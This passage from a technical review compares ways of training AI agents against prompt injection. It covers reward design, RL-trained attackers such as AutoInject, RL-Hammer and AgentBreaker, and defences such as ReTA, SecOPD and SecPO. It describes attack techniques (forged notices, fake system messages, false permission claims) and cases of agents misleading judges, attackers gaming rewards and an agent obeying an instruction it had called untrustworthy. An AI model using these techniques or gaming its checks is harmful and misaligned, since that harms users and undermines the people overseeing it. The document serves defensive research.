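The update makes runs with a positive advantage more likely. If all the runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

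*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. Training an agent against AgentDojo's fixed attacks cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds. If attacks were equally likely to succeed on every test case, the agent would resist every time in about 69% of groups of eight runs, up from under 2% before training. Further training on those attacks would add little, even if other attacks still worked.

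### A reward for each of the four outcomes

Suppose the assistant gets +1 for leaving Friday unchanged and −1 for adding "Balloon". The *AgentSafeEvo* reward adds a second score, +1 for completing the user's task and −1 for failing it.

| "Balloon" added? | Summary correct? | Resistance only | Resistance and task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | +1 | +2 |
| No | No | +1 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | −1 | 0 |
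| Yes | No | −1 | −2 |

An assistant that never opens the calendar always gets +1 for resistance, and training can make that behaviour more common. In eight runs of the same test case, the assistant might summarise the week and resist the attack three times, summarise the week and add the balloon three times, and refuse to open the calendar twice. With the resistance-only reward, each refusal has an advantage of +0.77 and the other six runs average −0.26, so the update pushes the assistant towards refusing. With the combined reward, these values become −0.77 and +0.26, so the update pushes it towards opening the calendar.

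Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the reward for progress on the user's task. Utility under attack fell from 83.1% to 49.2%. Without attacks, the agent completed 57.4% of tasks, fewer than the 63.2% it completed before any training. It also became less safe, as its attack success rate rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

The combined reward gives 0 both to a refusal and to a summary with an added balloon. This flaw may be acceptable for a balloon, but a bank would much rather have an assistant that does nothing than one that sends money to a stranger. In *CoDeL*, refusing an attack scores +2 and carrying it out scores −8, while the score for the user's task ranges from −2.5 to +1.2.

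Setting larger penalties for some harms probably has less effect than one would expect. Yang and colleagues standardise each reward component separately within a group of runs. If a group contains only refusals and successful attacks, the standardised scores depend only on how many there are of each, so a penalty of 2 would have the same effect as a penalty of 8. A developer who wants some harms to count for more would have to apply the weights after standardising.

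Clean tasks are necessary too, because an agent that sees an attack in every run could learn to distrust everything it reads. Half of the 12,000 starting points for reinforcement learning in *AgentSafeEvo* are benign, and *CoDeL* reserves a quarter of its training prompts for clean tasks by default.

Even with both checks, sensible behaviour can score 0. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting in experiments with AgentDojo. AgentDojo's tasks are designed for an agent that acts immediately, so nobody answers. An assistant that asked whether it should add the balloon would fail the user's task and score 0, the same score as one that added the balloon and finished the summary. A training environment therefore needs a simulated user who can reply.

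### Checks that an attacker cannot argue with

*AgentSafeEvo* uses a language model to judge both safety and utility, so the agent can raise its reward by misleading the judge. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only tasks that a short Python program can grade. This OpenAI dataset trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the developer's, the developer's outrank the user's, and text returned by tools comes last.

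Each task has a higher-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a grader. The instruction might be to keep a PIN secret. An attacking model fills the slot, and the grader searches the reply for the PIN.

The attacker can write only in the slot, so it cannot change what counts as a correct answer. The tasks are also deliberately easy, because otherwise the attacker could win by turning a simple counting exercise into one with thousands of words. The model would then miscount and lose its reward without having obeyed the wrong instruction.

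A language model writes the graders, along with sample replies that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues keep a task only if its grader separates the passing samples from the failing ones, and then review the tasks by hand. One group of tasks targets refusal directly. For example, the instruction might say that a password is not confidential, and the model fails if it refuses to share it.

The attacker's weights stay fixed during training, but the attacker can test several messages against the current model and revise them, so its attacks become harder as the model improves. After training, GPT-5 Mini's average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on the dataset's own refusal tasks rose from 79% to 100%, but its score on similar tasks from another dataset barely changed (91% to 90%). The gain on the dataset's own tasks therefore probably reflects mostly practice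 on those tasks, although the flat score on the other dataset suggests that the model had not started to refuse more. Its win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

*IH-Challenge* supports training but doesn't simulate a workplace. Its graders check the model's reply, and there is no calendar, for example, that the model could change. OpenAI's later *GPT-Red* instead adapts ordinary agent tasks. The attacker can edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and it gets no reward for an invalid attack.

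### AgentDojo as a training ground for an attacker

Chen and colleagues at ETH Zurich used AgentDojo to train an attacker called AutoInject. They treat writing an attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. The state is the attacker's goal, the user's request and the text written so far, and each action adds one token. When the text is complete, AgentDojo plants it, runs the agent and returns two scores. The "security" score is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, and the "utility" score is 1 if it completed the user's task.

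The attacker is a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes a suffix for one of AgentDojo's fixed templates. Most suffixes fail, so whole groups of attempts would get the same security score. Chen and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o mini compare each suffix with the best one so far and estimate the probability that the new one is more likely to work. The reward is

*R* = α × security + β × utility + γ × comparison,

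where the weight γ changes during training so that the comparison helps early on without later outweighing real successes.

AutoInject's reward is highest when the assistant adds the balloon and also delivers a correct summary, which would give the user little reason to look for a problem. In *AgentSafeEvo*, the attacker instead receives the negative of the agent's average reward, so it gains most when the agent also fails the user. An agent trained against that attacker may encounter more disruptive attacks and fewer stealthy ones.

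| Target | Best fixed template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

These are shares of scenarios broken. AutoInject could run the agent up to 260 times per scenario, while a template is a single fixed text, so part of the gap comes from the extra attempts. A further experiment on the Banking suite separates the two effects better:

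| Version of AutoInject | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without the comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

An untrained attacker model given many attempts succeeds in nine out of ten scenarios against GPT-4.1 nano, so training adds little. But training and the comparison score together double the success rate against GPT-5 nano.

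GPT-5 nano also completed more user tasks under AutoInject's attacks (90.2%) than without any attack (80.4%). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the utility score in the reward. Selection probably also contributed, because AutoInject searches many runs for one in which both the user's task and the attacker's task succeed. An outsider could not use the utility score in a live attack, since it requires knowing whether the user got what they asked for.

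### Splitting scenarios for a fair test

AutoInject normally trains and is scored on the same single scenario. This is reasonable for finding attacks, but it doesn't show whether the attacker has learned anything general. Chen and colleagues tested that separately by training on GPT-5 nano and moving the attacks to eight scenarios from all four AgentDojo suites. The attacks succeeded in 55.8% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent completed only 6.7% of user tasks under attack, compared with 50% without an attack.

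RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker trained on 114 Banking tasks, succeeded in two of the eight scenarios on GPT-5 nano, a rate of 25%. Both successes were in Banking, and it failed in every suite it had not trained on.

A random split of AgentDojo's scenarios would not reveal this kind of failure. The Workspace suite pairs 40 user tasks with 14 injection tasks, so a random test set would mostly contain tasks that also appear in the training set, in other pairs. If a developer reserves ten user tasks and four injection tasks for testing, 300 scenarios remain for training and 40 contain only reserved tasks. The other 220 pair a reserved task with a training task, and the developer can test on them separately.

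Attack techniques also need to be split between training and testing, and a catalogue's labels can help. Guo and colleagues tested their model on an attack they describe as held out, in which a fake system message is used for impersonation. But they had told the training attacker to explore many strategies, so it may have discovered impersonation too. Labelling the training attacks with a taxonomy such as PIAtlas would show whether it did.

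### NVIDIA's mock agents

NVIDIA's Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen wanted to train a small open model to attack agents, but they found no suitable dataset, and building thousands of real agents would have taken too long. They trained the model on imitation agents instead and used it as the attacker in AgentBreaker, a scanner they presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

They started with 500 profiles, such as an HR or finance assistant, each with two to ten tools. Combining each profile with three response styles and three security levels gave 4,500 mock agents, each played by a language model. They kept the 1,000 that differed most from one another. They then trained NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano to imitate about 5,000 examples produced by attacking these agents. Training changed 0.02% of the model's weights and took less than an hour on one multi-GPU machine.

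Lanyado and Cohen report two success rates. The exploit success rate is the share of vulnerable tools that the attacker managed to exploit, and the ASR is the share of all its attack texts that worked. SC Media (2026) gives these results:

| Attacker | Exploit success rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron after all changes | 66.1% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |

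Nemotron's exploit success rate was 52.4% before training and 59.6% after the first round. Lanyado and Cohen then removed failed attacks and refusals from the data, but they also added more attacking models and a panel of models to review each plan. The final gain of 6.5 points therefore cannot all be credited to training.

The small model's advantage in cost is clearer. An average scan cost about $0.007 with the small model and $0.69 with frontier models. For a company with 150,000 agents, one round of scans would cost roughly $1,000 instead of $100,000. A company that hosts the model also keeps details of its agents in-house.

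"Our attacker doesn't care if the agent is a real one or not," Cohen said. That is fair when the attacker is learning to question an agent and adjust an attack after a refusal. But a mock calendar assistant has no calendar, so the model playing it can say it has added "Balloon" when a real assistant's tool would have returned an error. The attacker also talks to the agent directly, so the examples are of little use for learning to hide text in an invitation.

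The judge also needed correcting. It counted a harmless command that printed a greeting as a successful exploit because the requested text appeared. Lanyado and Cohen changed the judge to look for a real effect. If they had used the original judge's verdicts as rewards, the attacker could have learned to print greetings rather than find exploits.

The probe for agents in garak has the same name, but its default attacker is a general open model with 120 billion parameters.

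### Adding attacks to environments that already exist

Many reinforcement-learning environments share a simple interface. One function, usually called reset, restores the starting state. Another, called step, takes the agent's action and returns the next observation and a reward. *GEM* (2025) offers this interface for language-model agents.

*DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to add attacks without rewriting the environment. The software wraps both functions and changes what the agent sees. A short configuration specifies which part the attacker controls, which attack to use and how to test whether it succeeded. In the calendar example, the attacker would control the calendar tool's results, the attack would be a forged notice, and the test would search for "Balloon". The same notice could then be used in an online shop with a different success test, which makes *DoomArena*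 well suited to running attacks from a catalogue.

Boisvert and colleagues built it for evaluation. A trainer could call the wrapped environment in the same way as the original, but the original reward usually covers only the user's task, so an agent that completed the summary and added the balloon would get the full reward. In a retail test in which the product catalogue contained the attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 18% of cases.

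*DoomArena* also illustrates the opposite mistake, which is to reward only resistance to attacks. In one web test, a judge model stopped the agent whenever it detected an attack. The attack success rate against the GPT-4o agent fell from 80.7% to 0%, which would get a perfect score under such a reward, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 11.4% to 0%.

In October 2025, Meta and the AI platform Hugging Face launched OpenEnv, a newer attempt at a common standard. It packages environments so that different training programs can run them through the same reset and step functions. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), OpenEnv supports training and evaluation but leaves the definition of rewards to other software. It therefore makes a calendar environment easier to share, but the developer still has to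 supply the attacks and set the reward for each outcome.

| Work | Built for | What a team training the calendar assistant would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Evaluation | More workplaces, a simulated user and a held-out split |
| *DoomArena* | Evaluation | A reward that combines both tasks |
| *IH-Challenge* | Training | A calendar and tools |
| AgentBreaker's mock agents | Training an attacker | Real state and planted attacks |
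| OpenEnv | Both | Attacks, checkers and a reward |

Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* still calls the project experimental and warns of bugs and interface changes. OpenEnv runs environments in isolated containers, which is very important when an attacker is learning inside them. The first agent that Lanyado and Cohen scanned had command-line access, and their attacker used it to delete the file system and crash the agent. They then limited the attacker to harmless demonstrations, but a training environment can allow the real action if it is isolated and software can restore the files before the next run.

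## Does training on known attacks protect an agent from new ones?

A team that has built a calendar environment, with planted text and a reward for each outcome, still has to choose which attacks to train on. The obvious choice is the attacks already in the catalogue. Training on these usually makes a model resist them, but it is harder to tell what else the model learns. It might learn that instructions in an invitation carry no authority, which would protect it from any wording, or it might learn only that certain kinds of text are suspicious.

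### Training on simple templates

StruQ and SecAlign, two early training recipes, put untrusted text in its own type of message and train the model to treat everything there as data. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two answers to the same input and makes one more likely relative to the other. The preferred answer follows the user's instruction, and the other follows the injected instruction.

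*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that SecAlign had taught models the shortcut of ignoring whichever instruction came last, because it always placed the injection at the end of the data. In AgentDojo, the last instruction can be the user's own request. A Llama 3.3 70B model trained with injections only at the end completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's user tasks. The benchmark's attacks never succeeded, probably because the agent did so little. Moving about half of the injections to the start of the data raised the share of completed tasks to 84.5%, while the attack success rate rose only to 1.9%.

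The training attacks in Meta-SecAlign, the improved method, are still very simple. In nine out of ten examples, an unrelated instruction sits before or after the data, with nothing to make it persuasive. The user might ask for a recipe, and the data would contain the name of a dish and a question about yoga. The other tenth imitate the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request. None of the examples involves tools, but the training carried over to agents. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of tool-using agents, the attack success rate against the 70B model fell from 53.8% to 0.5%.

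Two later papers from the same UC Berkeley group, *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) and *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), tested models trained this way against stronger attackers. The table combines their results with those from the original paper.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, text tasks | Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | 0.5% |
| Optimised with the model's gradients, text tasks | Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 47.1% |
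| Trained attacker, 10 attempts, text tasks | Qwen3.6-27B | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| Fixed, AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-27B | 26.9% | 2.2% |
| Search, 800 attempts, AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-27B | 81.3% | 78.8% |

In the last row, the search broke 65 of 80 scenarios without the defence and 63 with it, so the training barely reduced the number of scenarios that a persistent attacker could break. It may have made working attacks take longer to find, but these figures don't measure that.

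### When the training attacks cluster

One explanation is that the training attacks were too narrow. The University of Waterloo team that ran adaptive tests on 40 cases (He and colleagues, not the ASPIRE team) tried to broaden them by having an automated attacker write some. In a pilot, they used RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. They rewrote the runs with successful attacks as safe demonstrations and trained the model to imitate these alongside examples built from fixed templates.

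RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two of AgentDojo's built-in templates, a case of mode collapse. Training on them had mixed effects:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, one unseen family (AgentDojo's InjecAgent template) | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| ASR, average of five unseen families | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| ASR, adaptive genetic search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| User tasks completed under fixed attacks | 44.5% | 40.8% |
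| User tasks completed without attacks | 61.9% | 49.5% |

After training on clustered attacks, the average attack success rate across all five families fell by well over a third, and the genetic search also did worse. The first row, taken alone, suggests that such training makes a model more vulnerable to other attacks. He and colleagues emphasise that row, and Damianakis and Psounis cite it as evidence that a narrow attacker produces a narrow defender.

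The five "unseen" families include the two templates that RL-Hammer had converged on, so the average isn't clear evidence of generalisation either. Before training, those two templates had success rates of 27.4% and 41.9%. If both rates had fallen to zero, they would account for almost all of the improvement in the average. The other two families, apart from InjecAgent, would then have needed to fall by only about two points each.

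The pilot also compares the trained model with the untrained one, but not with a model trained the same way on the fixed templates alone, so it can't show that RL-Hammer's attacks caused the five-point rise on the InjecAgent template. Some of that rise, which is 21 of 420 cases, could be chance. The loss of ordinary ability is clearer, because after training the model completed about a fifth fewer user tasks when nobody was attacking it.

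### ReTA's dictionary of strategies

The full method, ReTA (reasoning-enabled task alignment), trains an attacker, then a defender. The attacker writes injections against a frozen, undefended copy of the model. It receives a reward when the attack succeeds and a smaller one when the attack uses an unfamiliar strategy.

To judge what is unfamiliar, ReTA needs a list of the strategies it has already seen. A language model reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it presents the attacker's goal. An embedding model turns the explanation into a vector, *x*. Dictionary learning then finds 32 reusable building blocks, called primitives, that can approximately reconstruct all these vectors. For a new injection, the program chooses weights *z* that minimise

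½‖*x* − *Vz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where the columns of *V* are the primitives. The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second penalises large weights, so that most of them end up at zero and a few primitives do the explaining.

A judge model then reads plain-language descriptions of the selected primitives and scores from 1 to 5 how fully they explain the new injection. The reward for diversity is

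1 − (score − 1) / 4,

which is 0 for a fully explained attack and 1 for one that the dictionary does not explain.

One primitive presents the attacker's goal as part of the workflow, such as an item on a to-do list. An invitation that listed the "Balloon" event among the meeting's action points would therefore receive little diversity reward, even if its wording were original. One that presented the event as part of a story might receive much more. Every 50 training steps, ReTA adds successful attacks that its current dictionary explains poorly to its archive and learns a new dictionary, so repeating the story framing stops bringing a large diversity reward.

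The dictionary serves much the same purpose as a catalogue, but it is built from the attacks that the attacking program has found, so nobody has to decide the classes in advance. However, it will never include a kind of attack that the program doesn't try, whereas PIAtlas at least lists techniques for somebody to try. The dictionary also changes during training and differs between runs, which makes it poorly suited to comparing projects.

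### Checking each action against the user's task

The second stage trains the defender on all the successful attacks. Before each action, the defender writes out its reasoning. A judge model checks that this reasoning identifies any text in the latest tool result that tries to redirect the agent, and that it shows the planned tool calls follow from the user's task alone.

If the user asked the agent to "summarise my week", adding an event on Friday fails the second check, whether the instruction to add it came from a forged notice or a supposed manager. He et al. consider the user's request a more stable basis for a decision than the appearance of the text, because the attacker can keep rewriting the invitation but can't change the request.

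The defender earns separate rewards for security (not carrying out the attacker's goal), utility (completing the user's task) and the quality of its reasoning. He and colleagues gave the reasoning a lower weight, because a model shouldn't score well for describing an attack while obeying it. They still found runs in which the model called an instruction untrustworthy and then used a tool to carry it out. The security and utility rewards depend only on how the run ends, and nothing checks whether each action agrees with the reasoning before it.

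The model also sometimes rejected details in outside text that the user's task depended on, such as an amount on a bill, because it judged them unsafe. For a calendar assistant, "deal with my invitations" would be much harder than "summarise my week", because the request doesn't settle which events to add and a legitimate action can depend on what an outsider wrote.

### Did rewarding diversity help?

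He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without the diversity reward. They divided each run into five phases of 50 steps and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. They then tested the defenders on ChatInject, an attack family they had kept out of training. The table also shows how well a fixed dictionary, built from the pilot's attacks, explained the attacks in each phase, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

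| Attacker | Explained, first phase | Explained, last phase | Held-out ASR, first phase | Held-out ASR, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without diversity reward | 0.797 | 0.860 | 20% | 25% |
| With diversity reward | 0.777 | 0.659 | 50% | 20% |

The trends are what He and colleagues hoped for. With the diversity reward, the attacks became less familiar and the defenders much better, while without it the attacks became more familiar and the defenders slightly worse. But the defenders in the two series started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart. The last defender trained with the reward was no better on ChatInject than the first one trained without it.

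Much of the fall from 50% to 20% may therefore be recovery from a bad first phase. All four success rates are multiples of 5%, so the test set may be small. If it had 40 cases, like the adaptive tests, the final gap would be two cases. Several runs from equal starting points would be much more convincing.

The explanation scores are clearer evidence that the reward changed what the attacker wrote. It is less certain that this variety is useful, since Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding from the RL-Hammer work that attackers tend to game diversity rewards. ReTA makes gaming harder by comparing explanations of strategies, so changing a few words earns little reward.

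### How well the finished defender did

ReTA trained on the shopping, GitHub and daily-life suites of AgentDyn, and He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Average over six adaptive attacks | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, no defence | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| ASR, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 5.00% |
| ASR, ReTA | 2.92% | 3.75% |
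| User tasks completed under attack, Meta-SecAlign | 69.2% | 47.9% |
| User tasks completed under attack, ReTA | 55.8% | 49.2% |

Each attack ran on 40 cases, ten from each AgentDojo suite, so one case changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. Across the 240 combinations of attack and case, ReTA's averages amount to seven successful attacks on Qwen and nine on Llama, compared with 30 and 12 for Meta-SecAlign. ReTA's advantage on Qwen is large, although it completed fewer user tasks there. Its advantage on Llama is only three successful attacks and comes entirely from the genetic search. Meta-SecAlign did slightly better against the other five attacks combined.

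The averages also understate how often an attacker who tried all six attacks could succeed. On Qwen, that attacker would have succeeded in three to seven of the 40 cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap.

A bigger concern is that the adaptive attacks were rather weak. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because the undefended model was vulnerable in them, yet the six attacks averaged 32.1% on undefended Qwen, slightly less than the five fixed families averaged on the full set of 420 cases (33.3%). Four of the six attackers were allowed 80 to 260 attempts per case. The AgentDojo search that succeeded in 78.8% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign was allowed 800 attempts and used a much stronger model to write the attacks. Its target was larger, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But nobody has reported testing ReTA against an attacker that strong,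 and ReTA's low averages shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed.

### Separating diverse attacks from reasoning

ReTA changes both the training attacks and the way the defender makes decisions. Two sets of experiments on Qwen3-4B help to separate these effects:

| Training | ASR, fixed held-out attacks | ASR, genetic search | User tasks completed without attacks |
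|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, pilot attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Imitation, pilot attacks, with reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed templates only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| ReTA's generated attacks, without the reasoning stage | 4.19% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full ReTA | 2.90% | 7.50% | 60.8% |

In the first two rows, the training attacks are still the pilot's clustered ones, and the only change is the addition of reasoning. ASR on the fixed attacks fell by about 15 points, and the genetic search's successes fell from 16 to 11. Reasoning helped a lot even when the training attacks were narrow.

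Replacing the fixed templates with ReTA's generated attacks, without adding the reasoning, had a larger effect on the genetic search, cutting its successes from 20 to seven. Adding the reasoning and the full set of rewards cut them to three. This suggests that better attacks contributed more than reasoning, but the generated attacks differ from the templates in strength as well as variety. To measure the effect of variety alone, He and colleagues would have needed to train a defender the same way on generated attacks that were equally successful but similar to one another.

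The second and fourth rows have the same ASR on fixed attacks, 4.19%, and the same share of user tasks completed under those attacks, 51.2%. Two different methods could match on both measures by chance, but it may also be a copying error. The figures for the genetic search differ, so they are a safer basis for comparing the two methods.

### Simple attacks with a better training signal

Peng and colleagues at Berkeley kept the simple training attacks and changed how the model learns from them. Suppose the assistant summarises the week correctly and then adds "Balloon". Most training methods give one score to the whole response, so the good summary and the bad action get the same feedback. SecOPD scores every token separately. The original model, which stays fixed, acts as a teacher and sees the same input with the injection removed. The feedback for each token is

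log *p*(token | clean input, teacher) − log *p*(token | attacked input, trained model).

The teacher scores the agent's output without the planted text in its input. Words in the summary are likely with or without the injection, so they score well, but the call that adds the balloon is unlikely without it, so it scores badly. The teacher doesn't have to be robust to attacks, because its input never contains one.

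Peng and colleagues tested this with PISmith, which trains a new attacker for each defended model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the table gives the share of 1,024 text tasks on which the attacker succeeded within ten attempts. The last row comes from the SecPO paper, which used a similar test and also measured 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign.

| Training | Attacks used in training | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.9% |
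| Meta-SecAlign | Simple templates | 94.0% |
| GRPO, one score per response | Simple templates | 61.2% |
| SecOPD, one score per token | Simple templates | 9.0% |
| SecPO | Attacks optimised against a smaller model | 1.8% |

SecOPD considerably complicates the argument for diversity. Its training attacks were about as simple as Meta-SecAlign's, but its ASR against an attacker not used in its training was about a tenth as high. Training on narrow templates can evidently produce a much more general defence, though DPO had failed to do so. The evidence is weaker for agents, because Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD on AgentDojo only with a fixed attack. Its ASR there was 4.7%, slightly better than Meta-SecAlign's 5.5%.

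SecOPD also trains a model to respond as if the injection weren't there, which includes not mentioning it in the reasoning. Peng and colleagues point out that this could hinder a monitor that looks for signs of an attack in the reasoning. ReTA does the opposite by training its defender to identify the suspicious text.

*SecPO* changes both the training signal and the attacks. DPO normally keeps the trained model close to the original, which is an odd reference point here because the original follows injected instructions. Chen and colleagues instead compare the trained model with the original's behaviour on the input without the injection. This gives more weight to examples where the injection most changed the original's preferences.

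While the model trains, an attacking model searches for injections that work against it. In each round, the attacker proposes eight versions of an injection, a judge scores the responses, and the attacker revises the best version. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the training step uses the strongest version found. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 19,157 examples this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

Three attack methods that Chen and colleagues kept out of training succeeded against their model in an average of 10.5% of cases, compared with 89.6% against Meta-SecAlign. They report that training on stronger attacks alone divided the success rates by between 1.5 and 14.5, depending on the attacker, and that the new loss divided them by a further 2.4 to 4.6. Dividing by 1.5 still leaves an attacker succeeding more than half of the time, so training on strong attacks was not enough by itself.

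The saved attacks also worked as a fixed training set. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on them without generating new ones, and the AgentDojo search then broke 8.8% of scenarios within 800 attempts instead of 78.8%. This is encouraging for teams deciding whether to share attack examples, because texts optimised against one small model helped protect a larger model from another family. It is also the strongest evidence here that training on known attacks can protect an agent from new ones, although the test setup added some protection by repeating the user's request.

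It is less clear how new the test attacks were. Chen and colleagues held out three search methods, but two of them resemble the one used in training: a language model rewrites an injection after seeing how earlier versions did. Different search methods can easily arrive at the same technique. One published training example disguises an extra task as a system note requiring a final validation step, much like the forged notices that worked for AutoPI. Labelling the training and test attacks with PIAtlas would show how many of the attacks the model resisted used a technique absent from its training.

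### Coverage with the training size held constant

A more varied training set is often also larger or stronger, but *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) controls for size. It treats jailbreaks as combinations of reusable skills, an idea that ReTA borrowed for its dictionary. According to Damianakis and Psounis, its main result for training is that robustness to unseen jailbreaks improves as the examples cover more skills, even when the number of examples stays the same.

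This finding on diversity is the most relevant to catalogues. It suggests that a developer with room for 10,000 examples should cover many skills with a few hundred examples each, rather than a handful with thousands each. Damianakis and Psounis also cite *HarmBench*, a jailbreak benchmark, which found that adversarial training protects least against attacks unlike those used in training.

Both results concern jailbreaks, and injections may behave differently. To resist a jailbreak, a model can look for a harmful request, which is often recognisable even when disguised. With an injection, the source of the request matters more, and a general rule about sources might protect the model from techniques it never saw in training. SecOPD's result fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

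### A gap that a construction catalogue would miss

Training a model to resist attacks that arrive one way can also leave it vulnerable to attacks that arrive another way. Damianakis and Psounis describe an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. After Anthropic trained the model to spot injections in tool results, early snapshots became more likely to obey an attacker's text when a user pasted it into the chat.

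A model that has learned to distrust tool results may conclude that instructions anywhere else are genuine, much as SecAlign's models learned that the last instruction was always the fake one. If a user then copies a suspicious invitation into the chat and asks what it means, the model may trust the attacker's instructions because they are in the user's message. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the snapshots got worse in one place while they improved in another.

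PIAtlas would not have revealed the gap, because it sorts attacks by how they are constructed and leaves out how they are delivered. A developer could train on all 34 techniques, plant every one of them in tool results, and still produce a model that obeys instructions in pasted text. The Berkeley recipes avoid the problem by requiring the surrounding software to mark which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues state in the Meta-SecAlign paper that the recipes can't protect an agent that has to work this out itself. Pasted text is a common case in which the software can't easily tell what is untrusted.

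Training examples should therefore vary the entry point as well as the technique, and they should include harmless instructions at each entry point. Without the harmless instructions, a model could learn to ignore all pasted text, and it would then fail a user who pastes a recipe and asks for help following it.

### Is it worth training on every class?

The evidence supports training on a wide range of attacks, mainly because narrow sets have left gaps in protection and adding variety takes little effort once a generator can write examples from a catalogue. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind trains Gemini on many kinds of attack because models trained on hand-written ones may not generalise.

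No published experiment has tested whether training needs every PIAtlas class by removing one class from a training set, keeping the set the same size and measuring the effect on attacks of that class. AutoPI's successful attacks already have technique labels, which would make such a test easier to set up. SecOPD suggests that some classes might be unnecessary if the training signal is good enough.

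The missing experiment, training without one class of attack and then testing on that class, looks feasible. Instruction manipulation appears in almost every injection, so a researcher couldn't remove it, but could leave out each of the other five classes in turn. With a comparison run on all six classes, that makes six training runs. Training Qwen3.6-27B on SecPO's saved attacks took seven hours on eight GPUs, so the six runs would need about 336 GPU-hours, plus the compute to attack the trained models. The researcher would have to replace every example that contains the omitted class, even in combination with others, with one from the remaining classes. The test would also need an adaptive attacker restricted to the omitted class, because a few fixed templates could again make a narrow defence look general.

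Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence favours spending a limited budget on improving the training signal and using attacks optimised against a model, rather than on filling the last empty class. Structural spoofing and social engineering are sensible places to start, since they dominate the successful attacks in several of the searches. Either way, the team should keep at least one of the six classes out of training so that it can check whether the agent has learned a general rule.

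## Can trained attackers replace the catalogue?

Attacks optimised against a model seem to be better training material than a set of attacks covering every class in a catalogue. A developer could therefore skip the catalogue and train a second model to write attacks, rewarding it for each one that works, without telling it which techniques to try. OpenAI has trained such an attacker on the scale of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, and Google DeepMind rewards its own for finding new techniques.

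### How an attacker learns, and why it repeats itself

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained RL-Hammer, the attacker whose clustered attacks spoiled ReTA's pilot. They started from a small Llama model and gave it no example attacks. For each goal, the attacker writes eight versions of the planted text. A program puts each version into a tool result and checks whether the target agent calls the right tool with the right arguments. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO then makes the successful texts more likely.

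Suppose one of eight calendar invitations, a forged software notice, gets the assistant to add "Balloon". After the update, the next eight invitations might include three forged notices, and the eight after that might include six. The attacker may then never try a story about a manager's approval, and the reward doesn't encourage it to, because that story would earn no more than another forged notice. This is how a reward for success alone leads to mode collapse. RL-Hammer tended to settle on one pattern for every goal. Wen and colleagues note that one could discard the trained model and paste its opening and closing sentences around any goal.

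Separate training runs converged on different patterns, including a very polite one and a commanding one. The patterns also vary with the target. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a new defence, includes RL-Hammer attacks trained against two defended models. Those for SecAlign are long and keep repeating the request, while those for the new defence are shorter and include a claim that the agent already has permission. The comparison covers only two goals, and the attacks on the new defence failed, so it is at most an illustration.

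RL-Hammer's results on other models show how specialised each attacker becomes. The table gives success rates for one attempt at each of 100 test cases from InjecAgent:

| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 63% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
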